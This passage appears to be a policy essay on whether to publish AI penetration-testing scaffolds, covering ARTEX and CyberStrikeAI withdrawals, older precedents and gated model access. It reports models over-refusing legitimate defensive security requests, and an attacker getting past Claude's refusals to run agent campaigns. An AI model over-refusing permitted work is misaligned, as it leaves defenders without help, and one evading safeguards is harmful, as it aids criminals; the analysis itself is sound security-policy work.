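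The effect on speed is easier to attribute to the scaffold. A model that waits for a person to approve each step can't attack 200 organisations in 11 days. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents did work on one company's network that would normally have taken several red teams about two weeks. The attacker said during negotiations that he had used the most advanced commercial models with scaffolds built for attacks. Ransomware criminals are not reliable witnesses, but he had little reason to make up that detail.

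However, any scaffold that runs agents in parallel would provide the speed, and attackers had several to choose from. If ARTEX had never come out, Vapor Panda could have used Cairn or PentAGI, or paid a programmer for a few weeks. For groups like this, premise 1 looks true of scaffolds in general, because state hackers had built one by 2025. Premise 1 is less certain for the criminal who attacked online shops. He could clearly automate things, but he left 14 control panels open on the internet, so it is unclear whether he would have written a reliable scaffold himself.

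Attackers also started using ARTEX so quickly that defenders had little time to prepare. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), Google's September report still described the more ambitious attackers as only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. Google and Mandiant published their advice on defending against ARTEX and similar tools on 30 October, about three months after ARTEX appeared.

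### Systems built to find and fix flaws

The best-measured defensive systems came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Each had built a system that reads a program's source code, looks for vulnerabilities, shows that they are real and writes patches, without human help. The teams had to release their systems as open source.

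DARPA planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. Together, the AI systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

These systems differ from Cairn and ARTEX in ways that favour defenders. They need the source code, and they produce a patch, which is useful only to someone who can change the program. The program's maintainer can apply it the same afternoon. An attacker can also run the systems on open-source software and keep the flaws secret. But the systems show that a flaw exists, often by crashing the program, and the attacker would still have to turn that flaw into a working break-in and find victims.

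The final tested what the systems could find in a few days under contest conditions. Its results don't show how many maintainers have used the systems since, or how many of the resulting patches they accepted. Volunteers run many open-source projects and have little time to check automated reports, and $152 per task is expensive for a project with no income. The 18 real flaws are better evidence of a benefit than the 54 planted ones, because attackers might otherwise have exploited the real ones.

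ARTEMIS is closer to the tools that attackers use because it tests a live network from the outside. It found nine valid vulnerabilities on the university's network, and 82% of its reports were correct. The cheaper version cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. An organisation that can afford only one human test a year could benefit considerably from running an agent every month.

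The experiment also showed that agents can't yet fully replace human testers, because they raised more false alarms and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen. False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A criminal who tries to break into a website wrongly reported as open wastes a few dollars, while a company that gets the same report needs an engineer to spend the morning checking it. Accounts of attacks by agents also call for some caution, because part of the record of what the agents achieved comes from their own logs, which may contain similar errors.

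### Defenders who use the same scaffolds as attackers

Some defenders also use Cairn and ARTEX. Fagerland found many apparently legitimate red-team operations on open Cairn panels, alongside malicious ones. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet, an unknown share of which belonged to red teams and researchers. These findings are the closest thing to a measurement of defensive use, but a poor one, because they don't show how many weaknesses the testers found or whether anyone fixed them.

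Defensive use of Cairn also creates a risk that earlier tools mostly did not. A Cairn panel lists the client's weaknesses, passwords and the routes by which the agents got in. If a red team forgets to protect the panel, it gives a criminal most of what he needs to attack the client. Fagerland found several clients exposed in this way. Criminals have also left panels unprotected, which let investigators read the attackers' instructions and warn victims while the attacks were still going on. Investigators would have found private scaffolds much harder to search for, because they wouldn't have known how to recognise them.

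In principle, scaffolds should speed up defenders as much as attackers. At $4 per attempt, a shop could attack its own website every week for about $200 a year, and the FBI recommends frequent automated testing for this reason. Such tests would probably have caught many of the familiar weaknesses that Cairn's agents exploited.

But a company can test only what it knows about and has the right to attack. The agents broke into a standalone support site at SharkNinja and a site that an outside vendor ran for Cummins. Such sites are easy to forget, and Cummins could not lawfully have pointed a scaffold at the vendor's computers without permission. ConnectWise's customers could likewise have tested their own networks every night and still have been exposed through a supplier. Attackers ignore these boundaries, so they can use the same scaffold against more systems than any single defender can.

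## What happens when a released tool is withdrawn

The owners of two of these scaffolds tried to withdraw them. Autumn-27 closed ARTEX's source in October 2026 and ThreatBook took down CyberStrikeAI in November, but other people kept supplying both. That fits premise 6, that nobody can undo a release. A withdrawal might still slow a tool's spread, and there are older cases to compare.

### Hidden Tear

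In August 2015 Utku Sen, a programmer in Turkey, posted the code of a ransomware program called Hidden Tear on GitHub. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment for the key. According to SecurityWeek, Sen meant it for students and as a "honeypot for script kiddies". He had deliberately weakened the encryption so that he could recover victims' files. Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs* adds that the original encrypted only the files in one test folder.

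For a while, the weakness in Sen's code let researchers crack two strains that criminals had built from it, Linux.Encoder and Cryptear.B. Cryptear.B also had a bug that made it encrypt its own key, so paying the ransom might not have recovered victims' files. The weakness was probably their best chance of getting them back.

Sen's next ransomware project, EDA2, had sound encryption. He put a weakness in the program that criminals would run on their server, so that he could break in and copy the victims' keys. A group used EDA2 to make ransomware called Magic and ran the server on a free web host. According to Tripwire, the host took the server down after a complaint, and the keys were lost. Sen said afterwards that he should have arranged for a second copy of the keys.

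The Magic group then blackmailed Sen. SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware* reports that the group offered to give victims their keys for free if he took down all his ransomware projects. He had already removed EDA2. He refused at first to remove Hidden Tear, but agreed after negotiations, which Softpedia's *Security researcher claims political harassment* describes.

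By then, in early 2016, the code had already spread. About a week later, a Kaspersky analyst looked through one class of Hidden Tear malware and found 24 more samples. Criminals presumably made most of those before the withdrawal, but new strains kept appearing. In August 2016, Antazo, Gelera and colleagues at Trend Micro described three that had emerged within one to two weeks and seemed to target businesses. That December, MalwareTech's *Why Open Source Ransomware is Such a Problem* (2016) listed 21 strains built on Sen's code. One, PokemonGO, was named after a game released in July 2016, so it must have come after the withdrawal.

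WatchGuard's *Ransomware* says that people copied the code to other sites and that attackers still use variants of it. It also says that criminals removed the backdoor Sen had included as a safeguard. Anyone could change the code, so the backdoor protected people only from criminals who left it in.

### Empire and the Exchange exploit

PowerShell Empire is a free framework for controlling Windows computers after a break-in. Its developers stopped maintaining it in 2019 but left the old code online. They felt they had succeeded in drawing attention to how much an intruder could do with PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. The security company BC Security took over a fork, updated it and kept adding features.

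An abandoned framework normally becomes less useful as security software gets better at detecting it and the programs it depends on change. BC Security's work on Empire prevented much of that decline, for testers and criminals alike. Empire is a poor test of removal because nobody removed it, but it suggests that a popular free tool can easily remain in use after its authors lose interest.

In March 2021, a researcher posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub for flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers. Microsoft had only just patched the flaws, and attackers were using them to break into servers around the world. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours because of those attacks. Some researchers accused Microsoft of protecting its own product while GitHub left up exploits for other companies' software. Others thought publishing the code was reckless while so many servers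 were unpatched.

Other people published working exploits within days, so the removal gave server owners very little extra time. That time may still have helped. At the pace Kenna and Cyentia measured for Microsoft's products, organisations fix about 9% of the remaining vulnerable machines every three days, and they probably moved faster in this emergency.

GitHub then consulted researchers and changed its policy to explicitly allow exploits and other code with both defensive and criminal uses. It may restrict such code in rare cases of widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site itself to deliver an ongoing attack, and the author can appeal. Someone who downloads a scaffold and runs it on their own server isn't using GitHub to deliver an attack, so the policy probably permits copies of ARTEX.

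### The two withdrawals of 2026

Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October. That week the South Korean government had said it was "highly likely" that hackers had used ARTEX in breaches at more than seven financial institutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese AI Tool Pulled to Prevent 'Misuse' after South Korea Hacks* (2026). Autumn-27 denied any connection with the attacks and wrote that ARTEX would become closed source and get no more updates.

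YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that on 13 November, five weeks after the withdrawal, the FBI said attackers were still using forks, archived copies and a paid edition. The FBI did not name the paid edition's seller. ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, examined 184 samples of ARTEX and sorted them into 11 families of forks, some with new names.

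The licence would have made a recall difficult even if Autumn-27 had known where every copy was. ARTEX came out under the AGPL, an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code as long as they share the source on the same terms. An author can't take that permission back from people who follow the terms. Autumn-27 could make future versions closed-source, but had no obvious legal way to make people delete the July one. Fortra, by contrast, could go to court over cracked copies of Cobalt Strike because it had never given anyone permission to share them.

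ThreatBook had owned CyberStrikeAI for about two months when it withdrew the tool on 26 November. The company said it did so because it had seen attackers worldwide increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including its own. It now sells a closed edition with more features to "verified enterprises only", so the withdrawal also removed a free competitor to its own product, though that doesn't make the stated reason false.

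CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks before its removal, according to The Hacker News. Many were probably idle, but even if 99% of the owners had deleted theirs, 13 would have remained, and any one of them would have been enough for the code to spread again. The fork count also excludes copies that people downloaded to their own computers.

### Why people keep copies online

Several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. Cox (2026) quotes one of them in his title, *I'm not going to remove the repository*. The title of Cox's longer article, *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere*, sums up the main argument for refusing, which is that deleting one copy achieves nothing while the others stay up.

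This is hard to dispute for determined attackers, since a group that can break into a foreign ministry can also find a fork. But everyone who hosts a copy can make the same argument by pointing to the other copies, just as someone who releases a tenth framework can point to the other nine. If all the hosts deleted their copies, ARTEX would be considerably harder to find.

The malware analyst who writes the blog MalwareTech used to host leaked malware code because he believed that criminals already had it and that honest researchers should have it too. He then found that many young people on low-end criminal forums hadn't known where to get the code, and they began passing around links to his collection. The code was already freely available on criminal forums, but search engines didn't index most of them, so hosting it on an ordinary website still spread it to more criminals.

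This is one person's observation, given without numbers, but it concerns exactly the people a withdrawal could affect. It applies less well to ARTEX than to leaked malware, because the withdrawal hardly hid ARTEX. Anyone who searched GitHub for it in November could still find copies.

Some redistributors also built on the old code. YAC News describes one fork presented as a continuously maintained version and another that translates ARTEX into English. The first gives users the updates that Autumn-27 had stopped, and the second may bring in people who couldn't follow the Chinese original. The developers can't justify this work by arguing that the code is already everywhere, because the updates and the translation didn't exist until they made them. They would need to argue that their improvements help defenders at least as much as attackers.

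### Backdoored copies

People who can no longer get a tool from its author have to trust a stranger's copy. One ready-to-run package of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. YAC News, citing a Cloud Security Alliance research note, reports that the package had about 9,000 downloads. Between 2 and 4 November, 62 ARTEX installations visible on the internet were running it. The Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

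Probably far fewer than 9,000 people were affected, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The 62 were roughly 4% of the live, publicly accessible installations that Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted in the same week.

A small share of public exploit repositories were already malicious before the withdrawal, but users can more easily avoid a bad copy when the author still publishes a good one. ThreatBook gave a similar warning about forks of CyberStrikeAI, telling users to "question their safety and reliability".

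A red team that installs the backdoored package could expose its client's passwords and weaknesses. The testing firm may then have to tell a client such as a bank that strangers have had access to its network. The backdoors may well have caught some criminals too, but a criminal who loses control of a rented server can rent another one.

### What withdrawal achieved

Stopping updates would make some tools much less useful to attackers. An abandoned collection of exploits, such as an old copy of Metasploit, mostly becomes less dangerous over time because it lacks exploits for newer targets. A scaffold depends less on its author and may become more dangerous for some time after it is abandoned, because users can keep connecting it to better models, at least until a model's interface changes and somebody has to adjust the code.

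Withdrawing a tool affects casual users more than determined ones. Suppose 1,000 attackers have a tool when its author withdraws it, and another 50 a week would have downloaded it. If a third of the newcomers give up when they find a dead link, the withdrawal keeps the tool from almost 900 people over the next year. The first 1,000 still have their copies, so an author who waits too long loses most of the benefit. The people who give up are also likely to be the least capable, and they would probably have caused less damage on average.

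Even unskilled users can do harm with open-source ransomware such as Hidden Tear. The MalwareTech blogger had never seen ransomware sold for less than a few thousand dollars before the first open-source version appeared, and he had seen people who couldn't program set up the free code easily. Someone who needed a free copy and couldn't find one might not have attacked.

By withdrawing a tool, its owner also signals to others that they consider the misuse serious. A company that finds CyberStrikeAI on its network can no longer assume that the tool's owner supports the project. ThreatBook acted seven weeks after Autumn-27 did, and may have found the decision easier because someone else had gone first. But news of a withdrawal also publicizes the tool, and some people must have first heard of ARTEX in October from stories about its removal.

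### Whether anyone has measured the effect

Nobody appears to have published a proper count of a tool's use before and after its withdrawal. The closest thing for Hidden Tear is the lists of its strains, but they mix strains from before and after the withdrawal, and the number of strains doesn't show how many people were infected.

The published counts for ARTEX date from about a month after its withdrawal. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) gave Censys's figure of 1,465 machines running exposed copies. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live. Testers and criminals routinely shut servers down when they finish a job, so the other 949 don't necessarily indicate a decline. Without a similar count from September, we can't tell whether use was rising or falling.

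Switzerland's cybersecurity agency said in November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had "almost doubled" since October, so closing ARTEX seems unlikely to have reduced the overall use of agents. But the figure isn't specific to ARTEX, and the number might have grown even more if Autumn-27 had left the code up.

A better test would compare ARTEX with Cairn, whose author did not withdraw it at the same time. Suppose a scan found 1,000 ARTEX servers and 400 Cairn servers just before the withdrawal, and 1,500 and 880 two months later. Cairn grew by 120% and ARTEX by 50%. If ARTEX would otherwise have grown as fast as Cairn, it would have reached 2,200 servers, so the withdrawal seems to have prevented 700.

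That conclusion could be badly wrong if people switched from ARTEX to Cairn. If 200 of the new Cairn servers belonged to people who would otherwise have used ARTEX, both tools would have grown by 70% without the withdrawal, to 1,700 ARTEX servers and 680 Cairn servers. The total would still have been 2,380, so the withdrawal would have changed which scaffold some attackers used without stopping any of them. Internet-scanning companies may already have the data for this comparison, but they would still need a way to estimate how many people switched.

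### What defenders lose

Supporters of open release often argue that withdrawing a tool hurts only honest people, because testers will respect the author's wishes while criminals keep their copies. This argument is in some tension with the claim that the code is already everywhere. If any criminal can quickly find a fork, so can a defender, and the AGPL permits the defender to use it.

Researchers who study ARTEX kept their access. ReversingLabs had its 184 samples, and two security teams were still testing the tool in December, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). Defenders had little to lose in Hidden Tear's case. MalwareTech argued that antivirus companies don't need ransomware's source code because they analyse the finished program, and that analysts learned very little from the open-source versions because they were so unlike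 the work of professional criminals.

The argument is stronger for a small company that used CyberStrikeAI to test its own website. A large firm can apply to ThreatBook for the closed edition. The small company may fail the vetting or be unable to afford the price, and would then have to switch to another free scaffold or trust a fork that might contain a backdoor. A careful company will hesitate to give a stranger's copy access to its passwords, while a criminal running it on a rented server risks less.

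Withdrawal can hurt cautious defenders more than attackers, even when both can still find the code. The harm depends on whether defenders have a trustworthy alternative. After GitHub removed the Exchange exploit, administrators could still install Microsoft's patch. After ThreatBook's decision, a small company could still try PentAGI or hire a tester for a day, but it had lost a free tool with an accountable owner.

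## What the record implies for releasing an agent scaffold

Autumn-27 and ThreatBook reconsidered only after other people had copies of their code. A developer whose scaffold is still private can choose whether to publish it and in what form. The record of older tools helps with that choice but doesn't settle it, because a scaffold needs a language model, no patch can stop it, and general-purpose coding agents may already do much of what it does.

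### The six premises applied to scaffolds

Premise 1, that attackers have the capability anyway, is stronger for scaffolds than for exploits, because coding agents have made software cheaper to write. In the earlier example based on Allodi and colleagues' model, an attacker with $10,000 to gain wouldn't spend $15,000 to write an exploit. If a coding agent lets him build what he needs for $5,000, he will attack whether or not someone releases a free copy. But defenders can also build their own tools cheaply, which weakens the Stanford paper's argument that many organisations couldn't otherwise get an agent like ARTEMIS.

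Premise 2 applies poorly to scaffolds when it comes to patching. Firesheep put pressure on a few companies that could each fix the problem, but no company is in that position with a scaffold. Publication can still help detection. Dekel and Fakterman found that agents leave distinct traces, so defenders who study a public scaffold should be able to recognise some of its users.

Premise 3, that restrictions on who can get a tool don't hold, is as true of a scaffold's code as it was of Cobalt Strike. It is less true of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. Customers never receive a copy that criminals could crack, so criminals have to steal an account, which the provider can close.

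There was already fairly good evidence that releasing a tool lowers attackers' costs and the skill they need. Scaffolds strengthen the case because they also save most of the time a Metasploit user spends on each target. Premise 5 is also stronger, since attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release and most organisations take longer than that to adopt a new tool.

Premise 6 applies more strongly to a scaffold that runs on any model, because old copies improve whenever a better model comes out. A scaffold that needs a specific hosted model is an exception. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend both models for all users until the government lifted the controls around the start of July. The suspension would have disabled any scaffold that depended on those models, along with every fork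 of it, but it would also have stopped a great deal of legitimate work.

### What a model provider can stop

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why providers struggle to tell which requests to refuse. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may maintain that code or may want to attack whoever runs it. But providers can see more than one request, and an account that sends thousands about 200 unrelated organisations is much more conspicuous than one that asks a single question.

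Refusals have not kept criminals off hosted models. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes CyberXero, a Russian-speaking broker who breaks into systems for money and ran 51 specialised agents on Claude Code. A single automated run scanned 4,708 targets and confirmed administrator access to 429 WordPress sites, about 9% of the targets. Claude refused some requests, but CyberXero got past enough refusals to continue. The security firm SOCRadar discovered the operation through a directory CyberXero had left open on the internet.

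Attackers can also use somebody else's account. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes hackers who used an administrator's leaked key to subscribe to AI models through a company's Amazon account. Such a customer looks like an established business to the provider.

A provider has no such control over open-weight models, which powered every operation in Unit 42's Cairn report. The provider can therefore make a scaffold safe to publish only if no open-weight model can run it well.

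Tests by the company Ridge Security give some idea of how much the choice of model matters. ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* reports that Ridge ran eight models in its own scaffold, in 96 tests on deliberately vulnerable systems. Grok 4.5 had the highest coverage, at 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 63% at $217 a run, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 52% at about $5.42. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B cost $2.32 a run and produced the most findings relative to the amount of text it processed.

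Ridge's test changed the model and kept the scaffold the same, so it can't support Ridge's conclusion that the scaffold matters more than the model. Ridge also has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the prices suggest that a criminal with a thousand targets would often choose a cheap model even if he could use the best one. Blocking his access to the best one would then make little difference.

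### What takes the place of a patch

A scaffold's developers have no vendor to warn about the scaffold itself, but they can still report each flaw it finds to the affected program's maintainers. Suppose it can find 300 flaws in popular open-source programs. If the developers report them all and maintainers fix 200 before the scaffold is released, attackers who download it will have 100 of them left to find.

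Running the scaffold privately for six months helps only with software that the author may lawfully examine. In the attacks of 2026, agents often got in through supplier portals and forgotten websites, which no outsider can test without permission, so a private run would not have helped the companies breached this way.

Maintainers also need time to check and fix each flaw. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6-Cyber model found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel, each of which could give an intruder more control over a computer. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos models. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that these partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

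### Coding agents as substitutes

CyberXero's campaign against WordPress sites shows that a general coding agent can do what a penetration-testing scaffold does. However, CyberXero had to arrange 51 specialised agents around Claude Code, which amounts to building a scaffold. It also connected PentAGI, the free scaffold, to Cobalt Strike for other tasks. That suggests Claude Code wasn't a complete substitute, although criminals may use a free tool just because it is available.

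A developer can measure how much a new scaffold would add by testing it against the same targets as the best general coding agent, with the same model. If the coding agent gets into 8 of 100 test sites and the scaffold gets into 9, publishing the scaffold gives attackers very little. If the scaffold gets into 24, it triples their success rate. The developer would need to repeat the test as models improve.

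### Seven ways to release a scaffold

| Form of release | Nearest precedent | What the precedent suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full open source | Metasploit | Many testers benefit and so do many criminals, permanently |
| Results without code | FireEye's detection rules and patch list, published without its stolen tools | Defenders can act, but other researchers can't check the work |
| Delayed release | Exploits held back for 90 days | The wait is useful only if defenders do something with it |
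| Defensive functions only | The AI Cyber Challenge systems, which find flaws and write patches | Maintainers gain more than attackers do |
| Source-available licence | Metasploit's change of licence after a company sold a copy | The owner gains a legal claim against businesses, but criminals ignore it |
| Hosted service | FireEye's red teams, which ran private tools for customers | The owner chooses the targets until somebody steals the tools |
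| Gated access | Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel | A popular product leaks, perhaps after two years |

Researchers delay releasing an exploit so that users can install the patch. There is no patch for a scaffold, so delaying its release leaves defenders no better prepared if nobody else has it in the meantime. The delay helps if the author uses it to report flaws or lets vetted defenders use the scaffold first.

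Leaving out the part that exploits flaws makes a scaffold less dangerous, but people can put it back. The attackers in Unit 42's report had added their own exploitation skills to Cairn, though the least capable criminals probably couldn't do the same. A scaffold that needs a program's source code has a stronger limit, because attackers don't have the code behind most companies' websites.

A source-available licence lets anyone read the code but restricts what they may do with it. If ARTEX had used one that barred redistribution, its author could have asked GitHub to remove the forks. Removing them would mainly have kept the code away from casual users.

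With a hosted service, the author keeps the code and can see every target. The service can require customers to prove they control a website before testing it, which would stop a stranger from using it against Deere. Anthropic already runs hosted tools for defenders. Its OSS Scanner gives open-source projects regular free scans, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service that scans customers' code and suggests patches.

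A hosted service that ran a thousand free tests a week would cost about $200,000 a year, assuming about $4 a site, which is what one criminal spent using Cairn. Few university groups could afford that. The service would also hold details of its customers' weaknesses in one place, which would make it worth attacking.

### Gated access to AI models

Since early 2026, AI companies have restricted who can use their models for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

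OpenAI's Daybreak programme now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security research. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a newer model, which it describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is offering this model first to a small number of approved customers because of the risk of misuse.

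Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). People who need more access can apply for one of three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
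| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit and tool development | Organisations | Up to 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The safeguards change what a customer can do. In OpenAI's own test of how often its models would carry out advanced attack tasks, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of the requests. The general model completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access, so Blue access is of almost no use to a tester whose job is advanced exploitation. The test did not measure how many criminals pass the identity check, and there is little public evidence about that.

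Safeguards that ignore who is asking can seriously hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in which students defend networks. The models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack, and they refused more often when users said they had permission. Newer models may do better, but the result supports checking users' identity rather than relying on how they word their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates.

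Theft does less lasting damage with a gated hosted model than with a gated program. Fortra could never make a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike expire. Somebody will probably steal an account for a popular hosted model eventually, but the thief loses access when the provider notices or the login expires. Anthropic makes approved organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September.

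Some honest testers can't qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A skilled freelancer would therefore be limited to the lowest tier, while criminals can use open-weight models without applying to anyone.

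### Saxe's case against restriction

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026) that restricting models makes everyone less safe. Most of his premises also apply to scaffolds.

Saxe starts from the premise that attackers and defenders can use the same capability, so the outcome depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. He is optimistic because defenders are far more numerous, have more AI chips, and can check their software before releasing it. He is right on all three points, but each defender protects only its own systems, and a criminal can look for the slowest one. By his own test of speed, the record since then is poor, because attackers took up ARTEX faster than most organisations install patches.

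Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain, because they are already losing and a skilled team can get into any organisation it wants. That may be right about one determined team and one target, but Saxe overlooks how many targets a team can attack, which is what scaffolds have changed most.

Saxe's next premise is that attackers already have powerful models. He thinks open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and he expects attackers to avoid closed models because dedicated teams monitor them. The first claim looks right, and Sam Rubin of Unit 42 said much the same to Sabin in November. The second is doubtful, since CyberXero and the criminal who attacked online shops both used Claude Code. These cases support his call for monitoring closed models, but they also mean that wider access to those models would help more criminals than he expects.

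Saxe then says that "the sky is not falling". AI that helps criminals trick people had been available for years without transforming crime, and in the threat reports he had seen, AI mostly improved existing tactics. That was fair at the time, but ARTEX came out 25 days later. By late August, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported Unit 42's view that attackers had gained the advantage. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that state groups and criminals were increasingly adopting frameworks with several agents. Unit 42's parent company and Google both sell security products, so they have some reason to sound alarmed. Saxe is still right that the tactics are mostly familiar, but there are many more attacks.

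He also argues that nobody can stop these capabilities from spreading, because that would require the United States and China to cooperate. He is probably right over several years, but a three-month delay has some value if defenders use it. For products that users patch quickly, three months is long enough to fix most machines.

Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, even though attackers could use them in private. He argues that much of the world might otherwise run its servers with models under Chinese control. That argument doesn't apply to scaffolds, because an American scaffold works with Chinese models too.

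His practical advice is that defenders should use AI to fix exposed administration pages, missing login protections and out-of-date software. This is well supported, because agents mostly exploit weaknesses of this kind. Defenders can do this work with hosted tools, so nobody needs to publish a scaffold that breaks into systems.

### The case for restraint

The best argument for restraint is that a developer can release a withheld scaffold later but can't take back one it has released. This argument is strongest when safeguards are immature. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, to the company's knowledge, no AI developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of models with Mythos's cyber capabilities. It added that strong, precise safeguards are hard to build because security work has both helpful and destructive uses.

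A free scaffold's safeguards are weaker than any hosted model's because users can remove them. The possible harm also goes beyond stolen data. John Hultquist of Google warned that state hackers could use scaffolds to disrupt critical systems before defenders can intervene.

However, delaying a release is worthwhile only if the delay brings some benefit, and there is little evidence that it does. In Mosk's data, early access to Mythos Preview hardly changed how many of the firms' flaws attackers exploited. Anthropic also sells access to the models it restricts, so it has a commercial interest in restricting them.

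Restraint can also leave defenders suddenly without tools, as it did when the export controls took away Anthropic's two models. A published scaffold and an open-weight model would have kept working.

Saxe makes the stronger case on hosted models. Providers can monitor customers and cancel accounts, so they can take the risk of admitting many more defenders than the 40 organisations that first got Mythos Preview. Restraint looks better for a scaffold that runs on open-weight models, because Saxe's policy for closed models relies on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response, and nobody can provide these once the scaffold is public.

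### A hypothetical release

Suppose a university group has built a scaffold that finds and exploits flaws in websites. No free tool does this as well, it works with open-weight models, and defenders can start using it as soon as attackers do. The group estimates that publishing it would add 1,000 successful attacks in the first year and prevent 1,200. Real estimates would be much less certain, but these help show what would change the decision to publish.

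| Case | Attacks added | Attacks prevented | Net effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 1,200 | −200 | Publish, narrowly |
| A comparable free tool exists | 100 | 120 | −20 | Hardly matters |
| Only a closed model can run it | 100 | 600 | −500 | Publish, for now |
| Defenders need six weeks to adopt it | 1,000 | 600 | +400 | Hold back |

In the second case, a free tool already does nine tenths of the job for both sides, so publication would do almost no harm and bring almost no benefit. The verdict changes if the existing tool finds flaws without exploiting them, because testers would already have most of what they need while criminals would still lack an important part. If publication added 500 attacks and prevented 120, the group should not publish, even though a similar tool was already public.

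In the third case, the model provider stops nine in ten criminals, and half of the honest testers fail its checks or never apply. Publication is still worthwhile as long as the provider stops more than 40% of the criminals. But the provider can stop them only until an open-weight model can run the scaffold, which Saxe estimates may take a few months. The group should decide as if such a model already existed, because it won't be able to recall the code.

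The fourth case depends on how quickly attackers work. The table assumes that half of the attacks that testing could prevent happen in the first six weeks, and publication becomes harmful once that share passes one sixth. Criminals don't spread their attacks evenly over the year, and one of them tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks. If they did spread them evenly, defenders could take nearly nine weeks to adopt the scaffold before publication became harmful.

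The group could deal with the fourth case by giving the scaffold to vetted defenders six weeks before everyone else, which would restore the numbers from the starting case. If 1,000 organisations took part, each with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing its copy, the chance of a leak in those six weeks would be about 11%. Small companies that learn of the scaffold only on publication day would still be late.

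A real group in December 2026 would face a mixture of these cases. Free scaffolds exist, they run on open-weight models, and most organisations are slow. If the new scaffold is no better than Cairn, publishing it would add about 100 attacks and prevent about 60 on the table's assumptions, a small enough difference that the scaffold's value for research and teaching could outweigh it. If the new scaffold is much better, the fourth case is the closest match.

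In that situation, the group could publish its paper and results immediately, run the scaffold on open-source software, and report any vulnerabilities it finds. Anthropic's rules would allow this once the group was approved, because independent coordinated disclosure by researchers counts as internal use. Universities can apply to the programme, but its published evidence requirements for Red Team Access cover testing firms and company or government red teams, so an academic lab might have trouble qualifying.

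The group could also apply to test websites for clients, with its own staff running the model and checking the reports. Anthropic does not yet approve reduced safeguards for services that let customers prompt the model themselves. A public website where anyone could enter a target would therefore have to use another company's model or an open-weight one, and the group would have to do all the vetting and monitoring itself.
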